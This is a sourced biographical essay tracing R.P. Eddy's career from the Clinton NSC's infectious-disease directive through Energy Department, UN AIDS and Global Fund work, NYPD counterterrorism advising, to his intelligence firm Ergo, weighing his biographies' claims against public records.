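# R.P. Eddy: career from the Clinton National Security Council to the intelligence firm Ergo

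## Education and early posts in the US government

R.P. Eddy is an American former US government and United Nations official. In 2006 he founded Ergo, a private intelligence firm that collects and analyses information for clients, largely by questioning people who have direct knowledge. With Richard A. Clarke, a former White House official, he wrote *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017), about experts whose well-founded warnings of disaster go unheeded. Much of his career, both in public office and in business, has concerned how to get early news of a danger to people who can act on it.

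Most accounts of Eddy's career come from biographies that he or his firm wrote. These are short, seldom give dates, and often use verbs such as "led" and "helped oversee" that leave the extent of his role unclear. Their claims about his first two government jobs need checking against official documents, but those documents contain much about the work and almost nothing about him.

Biographies give his full name as Randolph Post Eddy. According to Ergo's *R.P. Eddy*, he holds a B.Sc. in neuroscience from Brown University. The first post the biographies describe concerned infectious disease, so some training in biology would have been useful.

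### On the National Security Council staff

From 1994 to 1996, by these accounts, Eddy worked for the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body, with its own staff, that coordinates US foreign and security policy across government departments. According to the archived official guide *Presidential Decision Directives*, the NSC gathers facts and views from the agencies, analyses them, works out the options and presents them to the president. The president's decision then goes out as a decision directive, a written order that sets policy and assigns tasks to departments.

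President Clinton created two series of directives on his first day in office, according to the Clinton Presidential Library's *Presidential Directives*. Review directives order departments to study a question, while decision directives record the president's decisions. This distinction is relevant to one of the claims about Eddy.

A director on the NSC staff is responsible for one policy area but does not run a department, and ranks below the senior directors and the national security adviser. Elisa Harris, for example, was director for nonproliferation and export controls throughout the Clinton years. The Clinton Presidential Library describes her job as developing the administration's policy on chemical, biological and missile proliferation.

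*R.P. Eddy*, a biography on the website of the company Blackbird AI, and *About R P Eddy*, a note by the bookseller Porchlight Books, both describe Eddy as a director at the NSC, but neither specifies his area of responsibility. Other biographies say he worked on disease and bioterrorism there. If so, he would have handled outbreaks and the response to an attack, since Harris already covered the spread of biological weapons between states.

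### The infectious disease review

The main work that the biographies connect with his NSC years is a review of how the United States should deal with new and returning diseases. The review took eighteen months and had three steps.

The first was a working group convened on 14 December 1994 by the National Science and Technology Council, the White House's cabinet-level body for science policy. David Satcher, head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, chaired it. Its five sub-groups had co-chairs from the CDC, the Food and Drug Administration, the National Institutes of Health, the foreign aid agency USAID, the Defense Department and the State Department. The group's members included the NSC, and more than 17 agencies sent representatives, among them NASA and the Peace Corps.

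In September 1995 the group published the White House report *Global Microbial Threats in the 1990s*, which argued that success had made governments careless. Because of antibiotics and vaccines, rich countries had stopped paying much attention to infectious disease. Spending on control had fallen, and microbes had kept evolving. The group's best example was tuberculosis. The government stopped its surveillance of drug-resistant tuberculosis in 1986, and by 1993 resistant strains had become a public health crisis that cost millions of federal dollars to control. The group also argued that a global surveillance system in the 1970s might have caught AIDS before it became established in the United States, since African doctors had apparently seen cases of "slim disease" as early as 1962. That example is weaker because it assumes that a 1970s network would have picked out one unknown disease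 among the many that cause wasting.

At the time, there was no formal global system for monitoring infectious disease. News of outbreaks in remote places spread informally or not at all, and some governments kept quiet for fear of losing trade and tourists. The working group proposed building a network from the field stations and laboratories that American agencies already ran or supported in Africa, Asia and the Americas. Electronic links between these sites could form the core of the network, which health ministries, hospitals and the World Health Organization's reference centres would join over time. The group also expected the network to help after a terrorist attack with biological or chemical agents, and cited the March 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway.

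The third step was a presidential decision directive on emerging infectious diseases, PDD/NSTC-7, which Vice President Al Gore announced on 12 June 1996. The White House fact sheet *Addressing the Threat of Emerging Infectious Diseases* (1996) based the case for the directive mainly on two facts. The first was that the US death rate from infectious diseases, excluding HIV/AIDS, had risen by 22 percent between 1980 and 1992. Population growth does not explain a rise in the rate, though an ageing population might explain part of it. The second was that most American cities were within a 36-hour commercial flight of anywhere in the world, which is less than the incubation period of many infections. A traveller could therefore catch a disease abroad, land in Chicago feeling well and fall ill a few days later. Airport checks would miss the case, and only surveillance at the source or alert doctors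 at the destination would find it.

The directive divided the work by agency:

- The CDC was to strengthen state and local health departments, and to lead a review of quarantine and screening at ports of entry.
- The National Institutes of Health took charge of research, with particular emphasis on drug resistance.
- The Defense Department gained a new mission in global surveillance, using three laboratories at home and six overseas.
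- The State Department and the White House science office had to win support from other countries.

The fact sheet contains no budget for any of this. To keep the agencies working, the directive set up a standing task force, co-chaired by the CDC and the science office, that would report to the president every year through the National Science and Technology Council.

The fact sheet mentions security in two places. In the background section, the White House warned that the country was vulnerable to a release of biological agents by "rogue nations or terrorists". Under the quarantine review, the directive gave the NSC the only task it assigned to it by name, which was to make sure that any recommendations supported counterterrorism measures.

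There is a good case for treating natural and deliberate outbreaks together, and Christopher Chyba, a scientist who had served on the White House staff under Clinton, set it out at length in *Biological Terrorism, Emerging Diseases, and National Security*. A bomb or a nerve agent produces casualties at once, and fire crews and police rush to the scene. After a germ attack, the victims turn up days later in different surgeries and emergency rooms, and unless the attackers announce themselves, family doctors are the first people in a position to notice. The number of deaths then depends on what Chyba called sensitivity, the chance that a doctor recognises a case as unusual, and connectivity, the speed and accuracy with which the news reaches state and national authorities and other clinics. Both are equally useful against an ordinary epidemic. One of his examples is a businessman who arrived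 in New York from Mexico with smallpox and spent several hours sightseeing. He infected twelve people, two of whom died, and the city vaccinated more than six million within a month.

### Whether Eddy ran it

According to the Blackbird AI biography, Eddy "led the process to build the first White House policy on pandemic diseases". Elsewhere he is said to have run the review. The word "first" has support from Gore, who at the time called the directive the first national policy on the problem, though he was not a disinterested judge.

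The claim that Eddy "ran" the work is harder to support, because the formal lead at each step was outside the NSC. Satcher chaired the working group. The Federation of American Scientists' index lists the directive in the science council's own numbered series, which is separate from the NSC's. The task force that followed had co-chairs from the CDC and the science office.

Christopher Chyba also has a claim to the directive's text. A profile in the public database LittleSis, *Christopher Chyba*, credits him with drafting it as a consultant after he left the White House. He had worked there from 1993 to 1995, first on the NSC staff and then in the national security division of the science office, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Christopher F. Chyba*. The drafting claim also reads like a line from a professional biography, so it deserves some of the same caution, but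 it is narrower than Eddy's and describes a task that one person can do.

It is also unclear whether this was a "presidential review" in the official sense, which starts with a review directive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Presidential Directives* lists NSC reviews from January 1995 onwards on such matters as sanctions, emergency humanitarian relief and nonlethal weapons. None of the listed titles mentions infectious disease, although two reviews are listed by number only. The documents do show an interagency working group under a science committee.

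Searches of the Clinton Presidential Library's finding aids turn up no collection of Eddy's files, and his name does not appear in the working group's foreword or the White House fact sheet. A director could still have done a great deal of work in 1995 and left few public traces. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* notes that NSC staff do not routinely testify to Congress, and the library's file on Harris contains only what archivists selected in response to a freedom of information request.

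Eddy may have handled the subject for the NSC, which would fit all of this evidence, but no document confirms it. After the report came out in September 1995, someone on the White House staff had to take a draft directive around the agencies, collect their objections and get a text to the president. Chyba had left the staff by the end of that year, and Eddy's dates fit. If Eddy did that job, he could fairly say that he had led a process, but not that he had run the review, because Satcher ran it.

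### How far the post concerned counterterrorism

The biographies that describe Eddy's NSC work describe it as work on disease and bioterrorism, and the post was a counterterrorism post only to that extent. The administration's main counterterrorism policy was a separate directive in the NSC's own series, the White House's *U.S. Policy on Counterterrorism* (1995), which Clinton signed on 21 June 1995. It went to the attorney general, the directors of the FBI and central intelligence, and the heads of the main departments, including health and energy. The biographies do not connect Eddy with it.

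In *Infectious Disease in the Twenty-First Century*, an essay for the National War College, Mason (1999) described federal policy as running on two tracks: military and security agencies handled germs as weapons, and health officials handled them as disease. The Clinton administration kept both tracks and widened the first to include terrorism. PDD/NSTC-7 belonged mostly to the health track, but its one NSC clause extended to the security track. An NSC director for disease and bioterrorism would have worked where the two tracks met. That is a real and useful job, but someone who hears "White House counterterrorism" will probably picture hijackings and car bombs.

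Eddy's counterterrorism title comes from his next known domestic post, under Bill Richardson, Clinton's energy secretary. Some biographies describe him as Richardson's adviser on intelligence and counterterrorism, while Ergo's lists him only as a senior adviser.

### At the Energy Department

An energy secretary needs advice on intelligence because the department owns the laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons. This became the most exposed part of Richardson's job in early 1999, when news reports claimed that China might have acquired the design of the W88, a US nuclear warhead. Congress criticized security at the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, but the government never charged him with spying. The case ended in 2000, when Lee pleaded guilty to a single count over his handling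 of computer files and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, the judge apologized to him.

The handling of the inquiry embarrassed the department almost as much as the suspected theft. In October 1997 the FBI's Albuquerque office told a Los Alamos official that it saw no investigative reason to leave the suspect with access to secrets, but the official left the suspect in place. The Department of Energy (1999) announced in August 1999 that Richardson had asked the laboratory's director to hold a senior official accountable for not limiting the suspect's access.

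Richardson and the department's critics agreed that its structure was at fault but disagreed about how to fix it. "Whoever figured it out must've been smoking dope or drunk", Richardson told reporters, according to Government Executive's *DOE chief pledges organizational overhaul* (1999). He thought that headquarters had too little control over the laboratories. His plan, described in another release from the Department of Energy (1999), created a central Office of Security and Emergency Operations. He had already strengthened counterintelligence, the work of catching and blocking foreign spies.

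Richardson's opponents in Congress thought headquarters was the problem. Senators Kyl, Domenici and Murkowski took an amendment to reorganise the department's nuclear security before the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1999, at a hearing where Richardson also testified. The rival plan was a semi-autonomous agency inside the department. *The Science of Secrets* (Government Executive, 1999) reported that the agency's director would have independent security and counterintelligence staff and, on most issues, a blanket exemption from headquarters control. By mid-July Richardson would accept such an agency only if his new central offices kept their authority to oversee it. He was still bargaining in late August, when he offered to put a serving military officer in charge of counterintelligence if the unit stayed under his control, according to *Intelligence*, a short news item by Cole (1999).

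Congress largely got its way in the autumn of 1999, when it created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency for the department's nuclear weapons and related programmes. The law also split counterintelligence between an office inside the NNSA and another in the department proper, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Counterintelligence Reform at the Department of Energy*. Richardson's side later won a partial reversal on counterintelligence. After the department had complained for years that two offices worked badly, Congress let it merge them under departmental control in 2006, at first temporarily, according to the service's *Intelligence Reform at the Department of Energy*.

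Biographical accounts say Eddy helped create the NNSA, and the Blackbird AI version says he helped oversee intelligence and security for the whole nuclear weapons complex. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the history, because Congress designed the agency and Richardson, whom Eddy advised, spent the summer trying to weaken its independence. An adviser to Richardson may well have worked on the department's counter-proposals or on the compromise, which would be a contribution of sorts but would not make him one of the agency's founders in the ordinary sense.

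The claim about oversight is more plausible, if "helped" means advising the secretary. Formal authority lay with the department's security and counterintelligence chiefs and its inspectors. When a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives called in Richardson's "top security advisors", the chairman singled out Glenn Podonsky, the department's chief internal inspector, in opening remarks. Searches of Energy Department and congressional papers found no document that names Eddy, though a secretary's personal advisers seldom testify. The documents also show that the department was preoccupied with spies, whereas Eddy's title referred to terrorism.

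Neither Ergo nor Blackbird AI gives dates for Eddy's post at the Energy Department. Eddy also served as chief of staff to Richard Holbrooke, who became US ambassador to the United Nations in August 1999, while Richardson and Congress were still arguing. If Eddy joined Holbrooke at the start, he left the Energy Department before the law that created the NNSA took effect.

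## United Nations work on AIDS and advice to police on terrorism

Holbrooke was ambassador for 17 months, until the Clinton administration ended in January 2001. An ambassador's chief of staff runs the office, which means controlling what reaches the ambassador's desk, passing instructions to the rest of the mission and making sure people act on them.

### AIDS at the Security Council

The presidency of the UN Security Council rotates monthly among its members, and the president has considerable influence over the agenda. Holbrooke held it in January 2000 and devoted the month to Africa. On 10 January, Vice President Gore chaired a Council meeting on AIDS on the continent. None of the Council's more than 4,000 previous meetings had been on a health issue. China and Russia refused to take part and insisted that the Council was the wrong forum, according to Time's *Addressing Africa's Agony*.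 Their objection had some merit, because health normally belongs to the UN's Economic and Social Council.

One of Washington's two arguments for treating AIDS as a security matter came from US intelligence reports. According to Guttmacher Policy Review's *Global AIDS Crisis Deemed Threat to U.S., Human Security*, they predicted that mass deaths would strain new democracies and might contribute to wars that drew in the United States. That prediction has held up only in part. Garrett's *HIV and National Security* found that the epidemic weakened armies, police forces and economies, but hard-hit countries had stayed intact.

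The other argument concerned the UN's own soldiers. Holbrooke had visited Cambodia as a private citizen in 1992, become convinced that UN peacekeepers were spreading HIV there, and written to the head of the mission about it. This argument was a much better fit for the Security Council, which deploys peacekeepers.

The January session ended without any specific action. When the magazine POZ asked what would follow, Holbrooke's spokesperson answered, "We don't know yet" (*Cheap Veep*). Holbrooke (2000) later recalled in *Holbrooke following UN Vote on AIDS Resolution* that as late as March the Americans were unsure whether they could get AIDS mentioned even in the preamble of a resolution.

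### What Resolution 1308 could and could not do

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1308* on 17 July 2000. The Council encouraged governments to prepare their troops for peacekeeping with AIDS education, counselling, treatment and "voluntary and confidential testing", and asked the secretary-general to improve peacekeepers' training in prevention. It expressed only "keen interest" in further discussion of access to treatment, which had dominated that month's international AIDS conference in Durban.

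The Council could instruct the UN's own staff, but not the governments that supplied the soldiers. Holbrooke told the Council on the day of the vote that forcing countries to test their troops for HIV would violate their sovereignty. The United States tested all its soldiers before sending them abroad and kept home those who were positive. Other countries did not test. Holbrooke later said that some found testing culturally unacceptable, some could not afford it, and some had so many infected soldiers that testing would have shown they could not field a force.

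By December Holbrooke was criticizing the peacekeeping department in public. In *Ambassador Holbrooke Speaks Out on HIV/AIDS*, Holbrooke (2000) called its work on the resolution "inadequate and insufficient". He also said that East Timor had 20 reported cases of AIDS, after having none before the UN arrived. When reporters pressed him, he conceded that he did not know where the infections came from and that earlier reporting had been poor.

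He returned to the subject in his last speech to the Council, at the UN Security Council's *4259th meeting* (2001). His main example was two booklets that the UN gave to peacekeepers. They were five years old and too technical for an ordinary soldier, and they mentioned only once, in very small print on page 10, that people with HIV eventually die. Only two of the five posts in the department's medical unit were filled.

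Jean-Marie Guéhenno, the head of peacekeeping, reported that his staff had trained instructors in Zimbabwe, South Africa and Ghana, and that he had proposed that the UN reimburse governments for testing. That same morning he had signed a cooperation agreement with UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme. But he could not say how often peacekeepers infected others or became infected themselves. Countries at war seldom had reliable figures, and governments did not tell the UN which of their soldiers were infected, so nobody could show that the resolution had prevented infections.

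Its political effect is easier to see. According to Feldbaum's 2009 doctoral thesis, *The HIV/AIDS – National Security Nexus*, which drew on 27 interviews, the Council's meetings and the resolution helped move AIDS from health ministries to heads of state and contributed to a massive increase in funding. Feldbaum also found drawbacks to treating the disease as a security matter, including that governments classified public health data.

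### Whether Eddy drafted it

According to the Blackbird AI biography, *R.P. Eddy*, Eddy drafted the resolution while he was Holbrooke's chief of staff. Other biographies call him its principal drafter. The claim is plausible because the United States sponsored the text, so someone at the American mission probably wrote the first version. Eddy had also, by his own account, already worked on the 1996 disease directive.

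Holbrooke's public remarks do not confirm that Eddy was the "principal drafter" of the adopted text. In July he credited Peter Piot, the head of UNAIDS, and Barbara Lee, a congresswoman from California who had proposed a "Marshall Plan for AIDS". In December he mentioned support from France and the African states. In January he said that Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, had first suggested he spend time on AIDS, and he jokingly thanked his son for noticing the problem in Cambodia. He never mentioned Eddy in these remarks, but ambassadors often leave their staff out of speeches, so this counts only slightly against the claim. Holbrooke also called the outcome a compromise, which is a stronger reason for caution because it means other governments helped shape the final wording. Eddy may well have written an early draft, but the larger claim that he was the principal drafter of the adopted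 text needs confirmation from someone who saw it being written.

Some biographies also wrongly call Resolution 1308 the first resolution of the millennium. The UN Security Council's *Resolutions adopted by the Security Council in 2000* begins with Resolution 1285, on Croatia, and 1308 was the 24th of that year. If the millennium is counted from 2001, 1308 belongs to the previous one. The mistake probably comes from the January session, which Holbrooke liked to call the first meeting of the new millennium. Resolution 1308 was, however, the Council's first resolution on a health issue.

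### The Global Fund

Eddy next served as senior policy officer to Annan. The biographies give no dates for this post, but they connect it with the Global Fund, the international body that finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Ergo's and Blackbird AI's biographies both call Eddy "an architect" of the fund but get its name slightly wrong.

At an African summit in Abuja in April 2001, Annan called for an extra $7 billion to $10 billion a year to fight AIDS and other infectious diseases. The United States made the first pledge in May, and the G8 countries backed the fund at their Genoa summit in July. Crispus Kiyonga, a former Ugandan health minister, led a working group of donor and recipient governments, UN agencies, charities and companies that spent the autumn writing the fund's rules. The fund's board first met in January 2002 and approved its first grants that April.

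The fund pays for programmes but does not run them, and it has no offices in the countries it supports. It raises money in three-year rounds, mostly from governments. In each recipient country, a committee of officials, health groups and people affected by the diseases writes a proposal, which independent experts review. If the board approves the grant, the fund pays it in instalments to an organisation in the country, often the health ministry, and further payments depend on results. A local firm hired by the fund checks the accounts. Countries originally competed for grants, but since 2014 the fund has set an amount for each eligible country, based on its income and how much disease it has.

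In its 2025 results report, the fund said 70 million lives had been saved since 2002 and the combined death rate from the three diseases had fallen by 63 percent. In the countries where it invests, 25.6 million people were on HIV treatment in 2024, and programmes treated 7.4 million people for tuberculosis and handed out 162 million mosquito nets. These are results for whole national programmes, which governments and other donors also pay for, so the fund's own share is smaller, though still very large. The figure for lives saved comes from models that estimate how many people would have died without the programmes. At a summit in November 2025, donors pledged only $11.34 billion towards the fund's target of $18 billion.

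Many people helped design the fund. In January 2001 the economist Jeffrey Sachs and the lawyer Amir Attaran proposed in *The Lancet* that rich countries give billions of dollars a year in grants rather than loans, with independent scientists judging the proposals. France had suggested an international solidarity fund earlier, and Tunisia's ambassador praised the idea during the debate on Resolution 1308, according to the United Nations (2000). Annan appealed publicly for the fund, and Kiyonga's group settled how it would work.

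A policy officer in Annan's office could have helped to write the appeal, worked on the plan with donors or presented the UN's views to the working group. The biographies do not specify which of these Eddy did. Any of them would make him "an architect" only in the loose sense of one contributor among dozens.

The Blackbird AI biography also says that Annan and "this United Nations team" received a Nobel Peace Prize for their work on HIV. The Norwegian Nobel Committee divided the 2001 prize between the UN and Annan "for their work for a better organized and more peaceful world". The claim has some basis, because the committee praised Annan for taking on new challenges such as HIV/AIDS. But AIDS was one item in a general tribute, and the committee gave no award to a team. The Global Fund had not yet made a grant when the committee announced the prize in October 2001.

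When Eddy appeared before a House subcommittee in 2008, its chair introduced him as a former US representative to international negotiations, "including the creation of the International Criminal Court". Chairs usually take such introductions from material that the witness supplies, so this one adds little to the evidence from his biographies. The chair also did not say whether Eddy attended the 1998 conference that agreed the court's statute or the later talks on its rules. Eddy's reported part in African peace negotiations would fit with the work of Holbrooke's mission on the wars in Congo and Sierra Leone, but the evidence for it is no better.

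### A think tank for the police

After the September 2001 attacks, Eddy moved from public health to policing. The New York Police Department (NYPD) had decided that it could not rely on Washington to prevent another attack. It asked Eddy and the Manhattan Institute, a conservative New York policy institute, to build it a small think tank, according to *Testimony of R.P. Eddy before The House Committee on Homeland Security* (Eddy, 2008). Biographical accounts say that the think tank began as the Center for Tactical Counterterrorism and later merged into the institute's Center for Policing Terrorism. Private donors paid for it.

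His position there is a little unclear. The Blackbird AI biography calls him the center's founder, and he appeared at the 2008 hearing as its executive director. A month earlier, the programme for the Manhattan Institute's *First Preventers* conference (2008) had listed Tim Connors as director and Eddy as a senior fellow.

The center gave the police research, training and advice. Eddy told Congress that he had helped build the NYPD's foreign liaison programme, which posts New York officers with police forces abroad. Stephen Flynn, another witness, said that after the London bombings of July 2005, the programme's officer in Britain sent back photographs of the flat in Leeds where the bombers had made their explosives. The department rebuilt the flat inside two trailers and took almost every patrol officer through it, so that an officer called to a burglary could tell a bomb factory from a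 drug laboratory.

In Los Angeles the center helped the city's police, under Chief William Bratton, to start a National Counter-Terrorism Academy for state and local officers. The pilot course opened on 10 March 2008 and was due to run until the end of July. Its 60 to 70 students, from more than 27 agencies and companies, met for two hours every two weeks to study subjects such as radicalisation and terrorist finance, and investigators presented their own cases. On 15 May, two months after the course opened, Eddy testified that the academy had "already proven to be such a success" that it should expand across the country.

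### The first preventers argument

Eddy argued to Congress that local police should be "first preventers" of terrorism. The federal government had funded them as first responders or, in his words, "the clean-up crew". The full exchange is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Resilient Homeland* (2008).

He began by arguing that the next major attack was as likely to come from people already in the United States as from abroad. As evidence he cited bombings overseas, from Bali in 2002 to London in 2005, and eight American places where the authorities had disrupted "terrorist activities". Some of the American cases are weak evidence. The Syracuse case concerned a doctor whose charity broke the sanctions on Iraq, and prosecutors did not charge him with terrorism. In the Miami case, two juries had already failed to reach verdicts on most of the defendants by the time Eddy spoke.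 London had shown that homegrown plots were real, but the list does not establish that they were as likely as foreign plots to produce another attack on the scale of September 2001.

From there he argued that the information needed to stop such plots lies where the plotters live. Even foreign terrorists have to rent rooms and drive cars, and local police had stopped two of the September 2001 hijackers for traffic offences and let them go. This example better supports an argument for sharing federal information with local police, because the officers lacked information from federal agencies that would have identified the hijackers, and better local collection would not have supplied it.

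Eddy then argued that police are best placed to gather this information. The country had 730,000 local officers in more than 17,000 departments, and perhaps 2,500 FBI agents working on domestic terrorism. Officers know their districts, Eddy said, and residents generally trust them. They also have wider legal freedom than federal agents to look into local risks. The comparison of numbers overstates the police advantage because nearly all of those officers spend their days on other work, though they may still come across a plot while doing it.

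The best example came from a subcommittee member, who recalled a group in the Los Angeles area whose robberies were funding planned attacks. Police in Torrance had arrested two of the robbers in 2005 and found the plans when they searched a flat. Eddy replied that the officers "were sensitized via our program", but he called it the Lodi case, which was a separate FBI investigation in northern California. The academy did not exist in 2005, so he must have meant earlier work by the center, and he gave no details that anyone could use to check the claim.

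His last premise was that most departments were not collecting intelligence at all. He therefore thought Washington should help police gather their own information as well as share what it had. Flynn and the chair both saw excessive secrecy as a serious obstacle. Eddy thought it mattered less, because the most useful intelligence would be local and would pass between departments without ever being classified.

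He wanted "intelligence-led policing", in which a department seeks out information and uses it to decide where to send its officers. The cost would be small by federal standards, at less than $4 million for three years of the academy and under $100,000 a year in expenses for each officer posted abroad.

### The objection from New York

Eddy devoted one sentence of his written testimony to the question of whom police should watch when they look for plots before anyone has committed a crime. He said that departments should be "mindful of the past abuses" of the 1960s but were now very different organisations. Under questioning, he added that they should collect information in a constitutional manner. Amos Guiora, a law professor who testified beside him, was more worried, and told the subcommittee that turning police towards counterterrorism raised important constitutional questions.

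In 2011 the Associated Press revealed that the NYPD had a secret Demographics Unit, whose plainclothes officers visited mosques, cafés and shops in Muslim neighbourhoods and recorded what they saw and overheard. Most of the people in their reports were not suspected of anything. In 2013 civil rights groups published interviews with 57 Muslim New Yorkers, many of whom said they had become wary of praying in public or talking about politics. Groups campaigning against the programme chose whom to interview, so the interviews don't measure how common such fears were, but they do show how surveillance can damage the trust that Eddy counted among the advantages of local police.

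Thomas Galati, who commanded the department's intelligence division, testified in 2012 that the unit's work had not produced a lead or started an investigation in his six years there.

The department replied that the programme was legal and useful. Rules approved by a federal court allowed officers looking for terrorism to go anywhere open to the public. Commissioner Raymond Kelly maintained that the police followed leads and did not single out a religion. The department also saw the unit as a source of background knowledge, so that if a tip came in about a suspect from a particular country, detectives would know where that person might go. On that view, the number of leads is the wrong measure of the unit's value. But this makes its value very hard to test, and the people it watched were harmed whether or not it was useful.

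City officials also pointed to 14 plots against New York that had failed since 2001. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reviewed the list in 2012 and found only two or three clear-cut terrorist plots. One was the 2010 Times Square car bomb, which the police had not detected in advance and which failed to explode.

Eddy's known work for the NYPD was on the think tank and the liaison programme, and there is no evidence that he had any part in the Demographics Unit. His argument did not require such a unit, since neither the trailers nor the Torrance arrests involved monitoring people because of their religion. Bratton, his partner in the Los Angeles academy, became New York's police commissioner in 2014 and closed the unit that April.

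## Ergo and how the private intelligence firm works

Eddy was building a career in business while he advised the police. According to biographical accounts, he worked from 2002 at the Monitor Group, a strategy consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and from 2004 at the Gerson Lehrman Group in New York. Ergo's *R.P. Eddy* lists him as a team leader at Monitor and a managing director at Gerson Lehrman but gives no dates. Preqin's *Ergo*, an entry in a commercial database for investors, dates the firm's founding to 2006. According to Ergo's *Matthew Moneyhon*, Moneyhon co-founded the firm with Eddy after working at the State Department and Gerson Lehrman.

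### What Ergo took from Monitor and Gerson Lehrman

Monitor advised large companies on strategy. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a game theorist, was its lead expert on uncertainty and developed methods there for making decisions when much is unknown, according to his CV, *Bhaskar Chakravorti* (Chakravorti, 2017).

According to doc.surf's online encyclopedia entry *Gerson Lehrman Group*, Mark Gerson and Thomas Lehrman started the firm in 1998 to publish industry guidebooks for professional investors. Their clients preferred informal talks with experts to written reports, so in 1999 the founders stopped publishing and began selling subscriptions to a network of experts. A fund considering buying shares in a maker of hospital beds can use such a network to spend an hour on the phone with someone who used to buy beds for hospitals.

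Ergo's method looks like a combination of Gerson Lehrman's and Monitor's. Gerson Lehrman had shown that clients would pay to reach people whose knowledge isn't published. Monitor worked as consultants usually do, assigning a team to analyze one client's question. This is an inference from what the firms sold, but Ergo's staff list gives it some support, since Moneyhon also came from Gerson Lehrman and Monitor's founding chairman is now an Ergo adviser.

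### How an assignment works

Ergo describes parts of its method on its website, and a lawsuit in 2016 exposed the emails behind one complete assignment.

An assignment starts with a question that the client cannot answer from published material. In December 2015, for example, Seattle's city council voted to let drivers for Uber and Lyft form unions. Uber then had Ergo look into the city's "political stakeholders" and labour unions, according to The Stranger's *Uber Reportedly Hired an Intelligence Firm to Investigate Union Politics in Seattle* (2016), which credited the news to The Verge. Ergo answers a request with a written proposal setting out what it will try to learn and how. In the proposal in the court file, Ergo promised seven interviews.

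Ergo then looks for people with direct knowledge. It chooses them for relevant expertise, recommendations from people it trusts and what it calls "current access". For a question like the one about Seattle, these might include a former council aide, a union organiser and a lobbyist. Many of the people it approaches will not talk. In the court case, an Ergo investigator contacted 28 people and interviewed eight.

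People who still work at a company or a ministry have the freshest information, but they are also the most likely to have a duty to keep it confidential. An investor who trades on confidential company information may be breaking the law, so a firm that sells to hedge funds has to control what its sources pass on.

Ergo's analysts check a source's credentials, ask questions to find out what the person really knows, and compare the answers with those of other sources. The comparison works only if the sources are independent. If three officials heard the same rumour from one minister, their agreement adds almost no evidence, and an analyst who doesn't ask where each of them heard it will be too confident.

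The analyst then writes a draft. In the court case, the draft went back and forth with two partners before it reached the client, 15 days after the assignment was approved. When a project ends, the analysts rate each source, and the ratings affect what Ergo pays that person and whether it uses them again.

Paying for quality gives sources a reason to be careful, but it works badly for questions about the future because a short project ends before anyone knows whether a prediction was right. The analyst can judge only whether the source seemed well informed and agreed with the other sources. A lone expert with a correct but unpopular view, the sort of person Eddy's book *Warnings* is about, may therefore get a poor rating.

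### Who buys it, and what else they could buy

Ergo's customers are investors, multinational companies and governments. According to Courthouse News, Ergo claimed on its website in 2016 to have done 800 projects in nearly 120 countries. That would average about 80 a year since the firm began.

Some of this work is ordinary management consulting. Ergo's *Strategic Consulting* lists estimates of market size, comparisons with competitors and advice on entering or leaving a market, which the large consultancies also sell. But management consultants often spend months inside a client's business studying its costs and staff, while Ergo mostly questions outsiders about conditions beyond the client's business.

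Ergo interviews people, interprets their answers and gives the client a conclusion, whereas an expert network leaves the interviewing and interpretation to the client. Ergo's approach saves time and can keep the client's name out of the interviews, but the client has to trust Ergo's account of what people said and how Ergo got them to say it.

Ergo's work is harder to distinguish from a detective's. A detective usually investigates a particular person or event, and in New York needs a licence to do so. Ergo also sells due diligence, which means checking a person or company before a client does business with them. If the subject is one individual and the sources are that person's friends, this is very close to detective work.

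Ergo often quotes the *Harvard Business Review*'s description of it as "breaking from industry orthodoxy" with a "radically new model of consulting". The line comes from a 2010 article by Chakravorti, Monitor's former expert on uncertainty. Chakravorti worked at Monitor from 1994 until November 2005, so he and Eddy would have overlapped there if the usual dates for Eddy are right. There is no evidence that they worked together, and Chakravorti's CV lists no role at Ergo. In 2010 he was a partner at McKinsey, a much larger consulting firm, and had no obvious reason to promote a competitor. The overlap at Monitor is therefore weak grounds for suspecting a favour. A more important limitation is that the quotation is about the model's novelty, which doesn't show that it produces correct answers.

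### The firm in 2026

Eddy is still chief executive, and Moneyhon manages the consulting and due diligence businesses. The Middle East Institute's undated biography, *RP Eddy*, also describes Eddy as chairman of Ergo Investment Partners, the firm's investment arm, and chief executive of Four Rivers, a holding company focused on Burma. Blackbird AI's biography, *R.P. Eddy*, lists him as an adviser to Blackbird.

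Ergo has dozens of outside advisers. Those listed in Ergo's *Leadership* include a former chief of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and a former deputy commissioner for intelligence of the New York police, the force Eddy once advised. Others have commanded SEAL Team Six, run Germany's defence ministry and chaired the US agency that regulates futures trading. Ergo says they provide guidance and "frontline insights". Former officials lose their access to secret information, and what they know goes out of date. But they know who holds the jobs now and how such offices make decisions, which is probably more useful to a firm that depends on finding the right person to ask. The advisers' fame also helps to sell the service, however much they contribute to a given report.

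Ergo's most distinctive product is the Flashpoints Forum, a private membership group for executives, investors and officials. Its chairman is H.R. McMaster, President Trump's national security adviser in 2017 and 2018, according to Ergo's *H. R. McMaster*. Each month Ergo issues a forecast on a new political or economic question, according to Ergo's *The Flashpoints Forum*. Its analysts and advisers divide all possible outcomes into scenarios that do not overlap, then give each a probability, so that the total is 100 percent. They also choose "indicators and warnings", events that would make one scenario more likely. Ergo watches for these and updates members until the question is settled, which can take years. Members also get dinners, retreats and an annual conference.

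Investors can profit from such a forecast when it differs from what other investors expect. Suppose a bond will be worth $100 if a country stays at peace and $60 if it goes to war. If investors in general think the chance of war is 25 percent, the bond should trade at about $90. A member who believes a forecast of 60 percent would value the bond at $76 and sell. If the forecast is good, trades like this will make money on average, though any one of them can lose.

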